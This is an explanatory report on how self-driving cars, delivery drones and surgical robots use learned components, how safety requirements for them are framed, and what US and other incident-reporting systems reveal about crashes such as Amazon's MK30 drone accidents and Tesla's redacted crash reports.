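# Failures of self-driving cars, delivery drones and surgical robots, and the safety requirements drawn from them

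## Cars, drones and surgical robots: which parts are learned and what a safety requirement is

Software partly or wholly controls how self-driving cars, delivery drones and surgical robots move. A self-driving car carries passengers or goods on public roads without a human driver. A delivery drone flies a parcel to a customer and lowers or drops it. A surgical robot holds and moves instruments in or against a patient's body, usually while a surgeon steers it. All three can injure people, and some of the software in each may be learned from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

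A learned component is a part of the software whose behaviour engineers have fitted to data. It is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Training changes those values until the function's outputs match a set of examples. A learning-enabled system is a machine that relies on at least one learned component, together with its sensors, conventional code, operators and procedures. It can fail because of a loose connector, a badly written rule or a tired operator even when every network in it works as trained, so an accident is not in itself evidence about the learned software.

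### One cycle of the loop in a robotaxi

A robotaxi, or driverless taxi, senses, perceives, predicts, plans and acts, repeating these steps many times a second. It also has a fallback step in reserve. The hardware and software that do all the driving within stated conditions are called an automated driving system (ADS). Suppose a robotaxi is approaching a parked van as a pedestrian steps out from behind it.

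Sensing is physical measurement. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, fits its cars with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar gives three-dimensional shape, cameras capture signs and traffic-light colours, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog or dust that obscures a camera's view.

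Perception turns those readings into a description, such as a partly hidden pedestrian a certain number of metres ahead. At Waymo this step is learned. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that merges the camera, lidar and radar streams over time and outputs objects and their attributes. A slower network, trained with Google's Gemini model, interprets camera images of rare scenes. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle on a road whose lanes are physically clear, where the car should still turn round or take another route.

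Prediction estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds, and planning chooses the car's path and speed accordingly. Waymo now uses a learned model both to forecast the behaviour of other road users and to generate the car's trajectory. A separate onboard layer then checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based too, and lists reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) among its techniques.

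Acting means steering, braking and accelerating along the approved path. In most designs, conventional control code does this. Waymo's two accounts describe the system up to the trajectory but not the controller that follows it.

Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end design, but argues that people exaggerate the contrast between the two companies. In a purely end-to-end design, one network turns camera pixels into driving commands. Waymo objects that it is hard to follow how such a network reaches a decision. As a competitor, Waymo has an interest in making this objection, but it is relevant to accident investigation. If a car stores a list of the objects it perceived, an investigator can check whether the pedestrian was on it.

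Fallback is what the machine does when it detects a fault or leaves the conditions it was designed for. The standard vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International. In one of its examples, a driverless car suffers a failure, switches on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and summons help. SAE treats driving and fallback as distinct functions and notes that a system may be capable of one but not the other. It also separates fallback from remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice without steering it. For instance, if a car stops in front of a large object, a remote assistant who sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag can tell the car to proceed.

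### The same steps in a drone and in a surgical robot

A delivery drone does much of its planning before take-off. Wing, Alphabet's drone company, plans each route from weather data, maps of terrain and airspace, and the activity of other drones. In the air, conventional flight-control code normally keeps the aircraft stable and on course. A drone has less to predict than a car does, since it meets few other moving objects at cruising height.

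Delivery drones use learned models mainly for perception, especially at the delivery point. Wing's *Do delivery drones have cameras?* describes sensors that measure the distance to the ground and nearby obstacles, and learned vision models that label what is below as road, tree and so on. If a car is in the way, the drone moves over slightly. Amazon says its MK30 drone also uses machine learning to identify people, animals, obstacles and other aircraft. During descent, the MK30 can avoid trampolines and clotheslines that satellite images did not show.

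A drone cannot pull over, so its fallback is harder than a car's. Chain Store Age reports that on the MK30, a separate computer monitors the main flight-control algorithm and can hand control to a backup, which flies the aircraft home. heise online's *Amazon Prime Air* explains that when the drone has to come down early, it uses cameras and sensors such as radar to look for a spot free of people, animals and objects. An emergency landing therefore depends on perception after something else on the aircraft has broken.

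With the common type of surgical robot, the surgeon does all the perceiving, predicting and planning. To use the da Vinci, made by the US company Intuitive, a surgeon sits at a console, watches a camera image from inside the patient and moves hand controls. The software's main job is to act, by making the instruments reproduce the hand movements faithfully. If the robot develops a fault, the surgical team has to decide how to carry on.

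Few surgical robots are documented as using machine learning. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) identified 49 surgical robots in US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records for 2015 to 2023. Only two had machine-learning features in their FDA submissions. Those features helped to match the patient's anatomy to images, move the camera and take measurements. The makers of three more robots advertised machine learning or artificial intelligence that the FDA summaries did not mention, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Public documents therefore do not always show whether a given surgical robot contains a learned component.

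The count ends in 2023, and learned software has become more common since. Intuitive has added what it calls AI-powered navigation to Ion, a robot that guides biopsy tools deep into the lung. The lung may have moved since the patient's CT scan, so the suspicious spot may no longer be where the plan shows it. The new software compares live images with the plan and adjusts the view along the route. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had cleared it and that Intuitive would begin with a limited launch. Intuitive (2026) describes a robot that carries out parts of an operation under supervision as a "longer-term vision".

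### Levels of automation

Cars and surgical robots both have automation scales that run up to Level 5. The table shows SAE's driving levels beside the surgical levels. Lee and colleagues define surgical Levels 1 to 3 by what cleared robots do. The wording for surgical Levels 4 and 5 follows *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, and Level 0 comes from related six-step scales.

| Level | Driving | Surgery |
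|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does everything; the car may warn or briefly intervene | No autonomy |
| 1 | The system steers or controls speed, but not both | The surgeon controls the robot continuously |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed; the driver watches the road and supervises | The robot carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task |
| 3 | The ADS does all the driving within its design conditions; a person must take over on request | The robot also generates a plan for the individual patient |
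| 4 | The ADS does all the driving and its own fallback within its design conditions | The robot performs complete procedures with minimal human intervention |
| 5 | As Level 4, wherever a typically skilled person could drive | The robot operates without human involvement |

Robotaxis such as Waymo's are Level 4. Of the 49 surgical robots, 42 were at Level 1, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3. The surgical levels are less settled than the driving levels. Lee and colleagues assign Level 3 to a robot that mills bone while the surgeon supervises, but the 2026 article *Surgery 4.0* assigns Level 4 to the same kind of robot.

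Neither scale measures how much of a machine is learned. SAE points out that driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades. The bone-milling robot, TSolution One, designs a plan for the patient and then cuts automatically while the surgeon watches, yet Lee and colleagues list it as having no machine learning.

A machine's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as places, speeds, weather and traffic, in which it is meant to work without help. An airport shuttle can reach Level 4 so easily because its domain is narrow. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle designed only for a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. An ADS at Level 3 or 4 must itself recognise when it is leaving its domain, which adds another task for perception. Surgery has no equally established counterpart, though *The robotic PIANO*, a 2026 review,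 recommends specifying the operating domain, failure modes and plan for handing control back for every automated surgical function.

### Why a learned component resists specification

Conventional safety engineering starts from a specification, a written description of what each part must do. This works well for a brake controller, because an engineer can specify that brake pressure must reach a certain value within a certain time, and a colleague can read the code and test it against that requirement.

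Nobody can write a full specification for a pedestrian detector. A two-megapixel colour image consists of about six million numbers, and no one knows a rule for which combinations show a person, who may be crouching, carrying an umbrella or half hidden by a van. Engineers instead collect images, have people mark the pedestrians in them, and train the network to match the marks. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) quotes the slogan for this practice, "data is the new specification". If the images include nobody in a wheelchair, the specification is incomplete, and a reviewer has no written text in which to notice the omission.

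Bensalem and colleagues also give the problem a mathematical form. Let *f*(*x*) be the correct label for an input *x*, *N*(*x*) the network's answer, and *Op*(*x*) the probability that *x* turns up in use. The network's generalisation error is then

*G* = Σ 1[*N*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)] · *Op*(*x*),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs and the bracketed term counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. *G* is the chance of a mistake on a random input. Engineers can only estimate it, because they have neither *f* nor *Op* in full. They have the value of *f* at a finite number of labelled examples, and even there two people may label the same image differently.

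A small *G* can also hide dangerous errors. If one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair and the detector misses every one of them, its miss rate over all pedestrians rises by only about a tenth of a percentage point. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) argues more generally that minimising average error does not deal with this kind of uncertainty. Training data may come from different conditions than those of use, or from the right conditions but without examples of rare cases. Where such data is missing, the network's answer depends more on the model's built-in tendencies than on evidence.

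Engineers cannot yet prove mathematically that a whole self-driving car is safe. Bensalem and colleagues report that the methods for proving properties of neural networks can handle only limited numbers of neurons or of varying inputs. In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) knew of no way to establish that a self-driving car will never crash in real traffic, and they propose proving instead that the risk stays below a set threshold. For a pedestrian detector, engineers can set such a threshold by specifying how often it may be wrong, without defining what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. This is harder for a network that learns to steer, because engineers have to turn the requirement into a reward signal for training, and a poorly chosen reward can train the wrong behaviour.

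### Hazard, requirement and verification in one example

A hypothetical delivery drone lowers parcels on a line into gardens. Its operational design domain is daylight, moderate wind and gardens with an open patch at least six metres across.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. For a delivery drone, one hazard is a parcel coming down with a person underneath. A detector that misses the person is one cause of this hazard, and a head injury is the harm.

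A safety requirement is a checkable statement of what the system must or must not do to keep the risk from a hazard acceptable. For this drone, it might read: when a person comes within three metres of the drop point, the drone must stop lowering the parcel within half a second, in at least 9,999 cases out of 10,000. Later sections describe how engineers derive such requirements.

Verification means checking that the drone meets the requirement. Engineers can review line by line the code that halts the winch. For the detector, they have to run trials with people in many postures, clothes and kinds of light, and count the misses. Verification does not establish whether three metres was the right distance to require.

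Now suppose that a parcel hits somebody. The accident can show any of four things:

- A requirement was missing. The line caught on a washing line and flung the parcel at a neighbour, and the maker had written nothing about snagging.
- A requirement was wrong. In a wind well within the design domain the parcel swings out by four metres, so a three-metre limit could never have protected people nearby.
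- A requirement was present but not met. The detector misses people on sun loungers far more often than once in 10,000 times, or a coding error delays the stop by two seconds.
- A requirement was met and harm still occurred. The detector keeps to its permitted rate of misses, and the injured person was one of them.

A missing requirement has to be written, and a wrong one corrected. An unmet requirement calls for repairs to the machine and probably to the tests that passed it. If the drone met a sound requirement, the maker and the regulator have to decide whether they still accept the remaining risk. Safety standards reflect part of this division. Bensalem and colleagues note that the older standards concentrate on malfunctions, and that ISO 21448 addresses hazards that arise without a malfunction, from limited performance or from an incomplete or improper specification.

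Learned components make the last two cases in the list hard to tell apart. One wrong output from conventional code usually proves a defect. One missed person proves much less about a drone's detector if the requirement allows a certain rate of misses. Only a count over many thousands of deliveries would show whether the drone had stayed within that rate. An investigator therefore needs the wording of the requirement and the operating record as well as the facts of the accident. Makers seldom publish the requirement or the record, so outsiders mostly work from incident reports.

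## Where incident records come from and what they leave out

The fullest public records of these machines' failures come from US agencies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects reports of road crashes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) handle drone accidents, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles faults in surgical robots. These agencies gather reports to find defects and decide what to investigate. Their records are much less useful for estimating how often a machine fails or determining whether a learned component caused a failure.

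### Crash reports on cars

Since 2021, NHTSA has required named companies to report crashes under a Standing General Order. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), was issued in April 2025, took effect on 16 June and runs until April 2028. It applies only to the carmakers, developers and fleet operators that NHTSA has served with it, of which there are 106 according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026). Private owners do not have to report crashes.

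A crash counts if it happened on a public road in the US and the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. The 30-second window includes crashes in which the driver took over just before impact. The reporting deadline depends on the outcome and on whether the car had an automated driving system (ADS) or only Level 2 driver assistance.

| Outcome of the crash | Level 2 driver assistance | ADS |
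|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | No report | Within five days |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Only property damage, $1,000 or less | No report | By the 15th of the next month, if the ADS car was the only vehicle involved or struck something |

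The reporting period starts when the company has "notice" of the crash, which means information from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not the company has verified it. A company that later learns something materially new about one of the more serious crashes must update its report. Late or untruthful reporting can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day. NHTSA publishes the reports every month as spreadsheets, after removing personal details and anything the company claims is confidential.

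Earlier versions of the Order were stricter. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, and ADS operators had to report every crash, however minor, so counts from before and after June 2025 are not comparable. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published that May, NHTSA decided to keep the Order in its current form and said it was planning a rule to make it permanent.

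Level 2 crashes are the most likely to be missing from incident records, because most of the cars belong to private owners and the maker may never hear of a crash. NHTSA warns on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that a maker with good remote data links may report more crashes than its rivals simply because it learns of more. Consumer Reports (2026), drawing on an NTSB investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance, notes that Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later and of the other after a month, when NTSB investigators called. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that collection to transmit crash data.

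Consumer Reports wants to require any maker with the technical ability to monitor its cars to identify and report incidents. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, which it said already covers information from any source. That definition does little for cases like Ford's, in which no information arrived from any source for weeks.

The reports that NHTSA does receive have other problems. A first report may be incomplete or wrong, because the agency wants it while the evidence is fresh. Two companies may report the same crash if they hold different information, and NHTSA cannot always match their reports. Companies do not have to state how many vehicles they run or how many miles those vehicles cover, so a high count may reflect only a large fleet. When commenters asked for mileage, NHTSA replied that the Order is an early-warning mechanism and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons.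 It also declined to require reports of near misses, because of the extra burden on companies.

The form has no field for which part of the system failed or whether that part was machine-learned. In the public file, only the narrative might include this information. The company writes the narrative as free text and may ask NHTSA to withhold it.

### From a crash report to a recall

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation reads the crash reports alongside owners' complaints and news stories. If they suggest a possible defect, the office opens a preliminary evaluation. If that evaluation supports the concern, the office begins an engineering analysis, which is a longer technical study. NHTSA can then ask the maker for a recall, and order one if the maker refuses. Makers often issue a recall before the process reaches that stage.

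An investigation can open within days of a crash. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. Waymo told the agency the same day and filed its formal report on 28 January, when NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and, by Waymo's account, had minor injuries. NHTSA wanted to know whether the car had been cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. The notice does not establish which, if any, of perception, prediction and planning was at fault.

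Investigators can demand the details that crash reports lack. NHTSA questioned Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) after a news report of a car driving around a stopped school bus. The agency asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version was running in each incident. It also asked for an explanation of the car's decisions, and for video synchronised with the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. An engineer could often use that material to trace the failure to one part of the system. The incident that prompted the request was not a crash, so the Order had not required Waymo to report it.

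A company's answers to a regulator's questions may never become public. Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reported that Tesla had answered NHTSA's questions in meetings about its robotaxi service, and that no public version of the response was available.

A recall produces a more useful report. Under a regulation called Part 573, a maker that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days. The maker must describe the defect, estimate how many vehicles have it, list the events that led to the decision and set out the remedy, which can be an over-the-air update or a workshop repair. NHTSA publishes these reports, and for software defects they are often the clearest public description of what the car did wrong. However, the maker writes the description, and does not have to disclose whether the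 faulty part was learned from data or publish tests showing that the remedy works.

The NTSB, by contrast, investigates causes and has no power to regulate. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, says to expect a preliminary report within about 30 days of the NTSB taking up a case, then a detailed final report after 12 to 24 months, with recommendations for particular companies and agencies. The recommendations are not binding, and Koopman lists several for which the NTSB rated the response from NHTSA or its parent department unacceptable. Koopman also says that a December 2025 recall had not fully fixed the school-bus problem. The NTSB investigates only a small share of road crashes, and by the time a final report appears, the maker may have replaced the software several times.

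### Drone accidents

Under the NTSB's rules, a drone event is an accident if somebody dies or suffers serious injury, or if an aircraft that holds an airworthiness certificate or approval sustains substantial damage. The FAA's general rule for small drones requires operators to report a serious injury, a loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to other people's property within ten days. The big delivery companies fly as air carriers, outside that rule, so their reporting duties depend more on the terms of their individual approvals.

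An event below the NTSB's threshold may leave very little record. In November 2025 an Amazon MK30 drone clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, as it climbed away from a delivery. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* quotes an agency spokesperson calling this a "non-action event". Nobody was hurt, and the reported damage was to the drone's propellers. The NTSB did review two collisions from a month earlier, in which two MK30s hit a crane in Arizona and caught fire.

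Amazon reported the Waco strike itself, and the FAA opened an inquiry. But the NTSB is not investigating, so it will not publish a report on what the drone's sensors registered or whether a learned component missed the cable. The threshold for investigating makes sense for an agency with limited staff, but it is a poor way to find design faults, because the same fault can damage a propeller in one incident and injure someone in another.

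Drone records also lack a count of flights. When FLYING reported on Waco, Amazon had not given a delivery total since it passed 100 in 2023, so nobody outside the company could calculate its accident rate.

### Device reports on surgical robots

The FDA publishes reports on medical devices in a database called MAUDE. A manufacturer must report within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Hospitals have ten working days to report. They report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but normally report serious injuries only to the manufacturer. Reporting is voluntary for surgeons and patients.

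The FDA does not verify reports before adding them to MAUDE, its database of adverse events involving medical devices, and filing a report is not an admission that the device was at fault. The same event can appear more than once because a hospital, a manufacturer and a patient may each report it. MAUDE does not record the total number of operations performed, and its reports have no field for whether a learned component was involved.

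Report totals are hard to interpret, as FDA's figures for computer-controlled surgical instruments show. The agency's *TPLC* pages, which group reports by type of device, list these instruments under the product code NAY. Intuitive accounts for 47 of the 54 market clearances shown there. Reports under the code nearly quadrupled, from 12,872 in 2024 to 49,305 in 2025, and the count for part of 2026 is 33,444.

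The FDA gives no reason for the jump. More surgery could fully explain it only if the number of operations had also almost quadrupled in a year. The largest problem category is material that has split, been cut or torn, with 43,315 reports since 2021. The FDA does not break the categories down by year, but all NAY reports for 2021 to 2024 total 31,494, so at least 11,821 of the torn-material reports must date from 2025 or 2026. Torn material therefore probably accounts for a good part of the rise.

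Under the reporting rule, this could happen without any change in the robots. Whether a maker has to report a harmless malfunction depends on what it thinks could happen if the malfunction recurred. If a maker decides that a common kind of tear now qualifies, thousands of events it used to keep in its own files will start to appear in MAUDE. This explanation is a conjecture, and a worse batch of parts could produce the same jump.

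The information on patients also doesn't show whether the robots have become more dangerous. Of the 114,243 reports since 2021, 88,317 list no clinical signs, symptoms or conditions, and another 20,555 have too little information to tell. Bleeding appears in 1,444. These figures cover the whole period, but an analyst would need injuries per operation for each year, and the FDA's page gives neither the yearly injuries nor the number of operations. The figures don't show that the robots are safe, either. The page also lists 11 Intuitive recalls posted between January and July 2026, compared with four in all of 2025, and one of the 11 is in Class I, the most serious class.

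None of this is evidence about learned software. A tear is a mechanical fault, and none of the 50 problem categories listed for NAY mentions software. The 2,745 reports filed under "Unintended system motion" might stem from coding errors, worn cables or slips of the surgeon's hand.

### What the EU, the UK and China collect

Makers elsewhere have similar duties, but the authorities there publish far less about individual cases. The EU applies UN Regulation 171 to driver assistance systems. The regulation, as quoted in the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Public Comments* (2026), requires the maker to notify the approval authority "as soon as practical" of any safety-critical occurrence it learns of in which the system was on or had been on within the previous five seconds. EU law also requires makers of medical devices to report serious incidents within 15 days in most cases.

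In the UK, medical device makers report to the medicines regulator, the MHRA, while the Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates serious drone accidents and publishes its findings. China requires makers to report deaths linked to medical devices within seven days and serious injuries within 20. A 2025 Chinese government notice extended accident reporting to cars with driver assistance.

European approval files can also be closed. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that the Dutch file on Tesla's system is sealed.

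### Redacted narratives and the argument over disclosure

NHTSA's Order lets a company claim confidentiality for three fields: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative. Tesla has used this option far more than any other company. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, last updated in October 2026, finds that Tesla files about 85% of all Level 2 reports and has redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its own. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Electrek is an outspoken critic of the practice, but it works from NHTSA's published files, where anyone can check the redactions.

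Reporters match the unredacted fields in crash reports, such as city, month, time and speed, to local news of fatal crashes. In Lake Mary, Florida, a lorry ran into a Tesla that had stopped in a live motorway lane, killing the driver. State troopers could not explain why the car had stopped. Tesla's report shows that driver assistance was engaged and the speed was zero, but the account of what happened is blacked out. A nearly identical fatal crash happened in Mesa, Arizona, weeks later.

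These matches do not prove that software stopped either car, because under the Order "engaged" covers any use in the 30 seconds before a crash, and even a rejected attempt to switch the system on. The fields also do not show whether the driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's older product, or the newer Full Self-Driving (FSD). Electrek has to guess from the manoeuvre, for instance that a car turning left at a junction was probably on FSD. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, still reported deaths without specifying which system was in use.

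Tesla gives commercial reasons for withholding incident data. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), which covers material on eight incidents, says release would reveal what its software can do, what data its cars capture and how it investigates incidents. In court, Tesla argued that rivals could use crash data to judge the effectiveness of each software version, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. A federal judge largely agreed in a case brought by The Washington Post. According to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026), the judge ruled that version data and narratives are confidential because disclosure would cause competitive harm, but that NHTSA had not shown that releasing the operational design domain field would cause such harm.

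Rivals and the public both want the version data because comparing crashes by version can reveal a regression, meaning behaviour that was right before an update and wrong after it. Redacting that data prevents both groups from looking for regressions in the file.

Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details are trade secrets, but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. NHTSA responds that the law forbids it to release confidential business information, and that it will keep reviewing what companies have marked as confidential. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, says the data are of limited use without the number of vehicles or the miles driven, and wants Level 2 reporting dropped. It is right about the missing mileage, but its own members hold many of those figures, and ending the reports would leave outsiders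 with even less information.

Tesla was the only ADS operator to redact every crash narrative, until it released all 17 in May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reproduces them. In six of the crashes, the Tesla was stationary when something hit it. In two others, which Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* also reports, a remote operator was driving and hit a fence in one and a construction barricade in the other. With the narratives redacted, those two had looked like failures of the automation. Disclosure mostly helped Tesla, and the company has continued to release narratives for at least some later crashes. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* includes one from September 2026 about a robotaxi that hit a pothole.

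Even a full narrative rarely identifies which part of the system failed. In September 2025 one of Tesla's robotaxis turned left into a car park and hit a metal chain at 6 mph. Tesla's account doesn't show whether the cameras failed to resolve the chain, the network failed to recognise it, or the planner misjudged the gap.

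## Delivery drones: measuring height and detecting obstacles

A delivery drone must measure its height above the ground and detect obstacles in its path. Failures at each task have caused Amazon's MK30 drones to crash. Flight data and federal findings make some of these crashes easier to reconstruct than most robotaxi crashes, but they seldom show which software produced an error or whether that software was trained on data.

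### Two drones that shut down in mid-air

On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing a software update on its MK30 drones at Pendleton, Oregon. Shortly before 10 a.m., one drone dropped a package at a dummy house, returned to an asphalt pad and began to land. At about 217 feet (66 metres), it cut power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet. False lidar readings had indicated that the drones were on the ground, so the software cut the power as it would after a landing, according to *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), Claims Journal's reprint of a Bloomberg investigation that drew on NTSB documents.

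RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's probable cause for case WPR25LA063, "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power in flight. Nobody was hurt, but the same fault over a street could kill someone. The MK30 has a maximum weight of 82 pounds, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) on a later test accident, and an object that falls 217 feet without air resistance lands at about 80 mph.

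A lidar altimeter measures height by timing a laser pulse to the ground and back, which takes about 440 billionths of a second from 66 metres up. A raindrop or speck of dust just below the sensor also reflects a little light, and this weak echo arrives much sooner. The software has to discard such echoes. If an update makes it accept them, it can calculate a height near zero while the drone is far above the ground. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* describes the update as a tweak that increased the sensors' sensitivity, which would fit this mechanism.

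Published accounts conflict on whether it was raining. Bloomberg described a light rain and, citing the NTSB, reported that the update had made the lidar more prone to error in rain. FLYING, citing the NTSB's final report, wrote that there was no rain in the area that day. The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention rain. The record lists the weather as suitable for visual flight, but light rain can fall in good visibility. A shower may have crossed the range without reaching the nearest weather station, but that is a guess. Rain is at best an unproven trigger, because FLYING relied on the later and more formal document.

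Amazon had to test its fix in rain if rain set off the false readings. But if the air was dry, something else set them off, and software that passed a test in rain could still fail again.

Amazon suspended deliveries in January 2025 and later explained that dust around its Phoenix-area site could, in "extremely rare cases", distort altitude data. It said the Pendleton crashes were not the "primary reason" for the pause. The FAA approved changes to the altitude-sensing system on 12 March. FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action* reports that Amazon made more than 5,000 test flights before deliveries resumed.

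It is unknown whether a learned component failed at Pendleton. OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, attributes the crashes to an "AI malfunction". However, the register marks that text as AI-generated, and the faults it lists are bad lidar readings and a missing backup sensor. A programmer can hand-write the rule that filters lidar echoes, and the NTSB's probable cause does not specify what kind of code the update changed.

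### The missing switches and two-out-of-three voting

Besides lidar, the MK30's predecessor, the MK27, used two metal prongs called squat switches to confirm a landing. They stuck out below the body and pushed in when the drone touched the ground. According to one of Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the MK27 registered a landing only if at least two of the three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, detected one. Under that rule, a false lidar reading at 217 feet would not have been enough to register a landing, provided both switches were working.

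Amazon has not explained why it left the switches off the MK30, but one of Bloomberg's sources pointed to a change in how the company delivers. Amazon designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens, whereas the MK30 drops parcels from about 13 feet, so it has less need to detect a touchdown on grass.

In Claims Journal, an Amazon spokesperson calls Bloomberg's reporting "misleading" and says it is irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented a past accident. She says that Amazon found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that regulators validated the design, and that the MK30 is safer than its predecessor. Nobody can rerun the flights with switches fitted to see whether the outcome would change. The spokesperson also says Amazon now uses several sensor inputs to eliminate the possibility that one errant lidar reading causes an accident, which suggests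 that one could have done so before the change. She declined to explain how the new arrangement works.

The benefit of voting is easy to calculate. Suppose each of three sensors wrongly reports a landing with probability *p* = 0.001, and suppose the errors are independent. The vote is wrong if exactly two sensors are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

*P* = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.000003.

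That is about three errors in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million for a single sensor.

Sensors on the same aircraft are rarely independent, though, because they share a power supply, the weather and often some software. In a shared-cause failure, one event makes several supposedly separate parts fail together. Suppose that 5% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that affects all three. Such a failure has a probability of 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million, and voting can't correct it because all three sensors give the same wrong reading. The other 95% of failures remain independent and make the vote fail only 2.7 times in a million. The total is 52.7 in a million, about 95% of it from the shared cause.

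The table extends the example to two stricter arrangements. Figures are false landing signals per million checks.

| Rule for accepting a landing | All failures independent | 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two of three agree | 3.0 | 52.7 |
| Three of five agree | 0.01 | 50.0 |
| All three of three agree | 0.001 | 50.0 |

Adding sensors of the same kind, or requiring them all to agree, barely helps when the same cause can make them all give false readings. Requiring agreement also means that one faulty sensor can keep the propellers turning after a real landing. A better approach is to combine sensors that fail for different reasons. A lidar and a squat switch work well together because rain that causes lidar errors does not press the switch, and mud that jams the switch need not affect the lidar. A barometer or satellite positioning is too imprecise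 to detect the moment of touchdown, but could distinguish 217 feet from zero.

The 5% figure is invented, and Amazon has not published the real one. But the two Pendleton drones crashed four minutes apart after an update, which is consistent with a shared cause across the fleet. Learned components can also fail together, since two networks trained on the same images are likely to miss some of the same objects.

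These small probabilities matter more as the number of flights grows. In a document on proposed operations in Florida, the FAA reports that Amazon projects up to 1,000 MK30 flights a day from each of six sites. With one landing check per flight, the sensors in the example would produce a false signal somewhere across those sites about once every eight weeks if they were independent, and about once every three days with the shared cause.

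### The crane at Tolleson

On 1 October 2025, two MK30 drones on commercial flights hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. It was daylight, with calm wind and ten miles of visibility. NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial archive of the agency's records, gives the factual narrative of the first strike, and a companion page (NTSB Reports, 2025) covers the second.

| Local time | Event |
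|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a work site about 1.25 miles north-east of Amazon's launch point |
| About 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | The crane crew raises the boom |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone departs |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop about 200 feet above the ground, some 150 feet west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone departs |
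| 09:58:08 | Contact with it ends at about 60 feet, some 160 feet east of the crane |

Amazon normally scanned for obstacles twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The crane was already on site during the morning scan, but its boom was down. The crew raised the boom within about an hour, and it was up for nearly two hours before the first strike. Scanning more often would shorten such gaps, but a crane that goes up in half an hour can still appear between scans.

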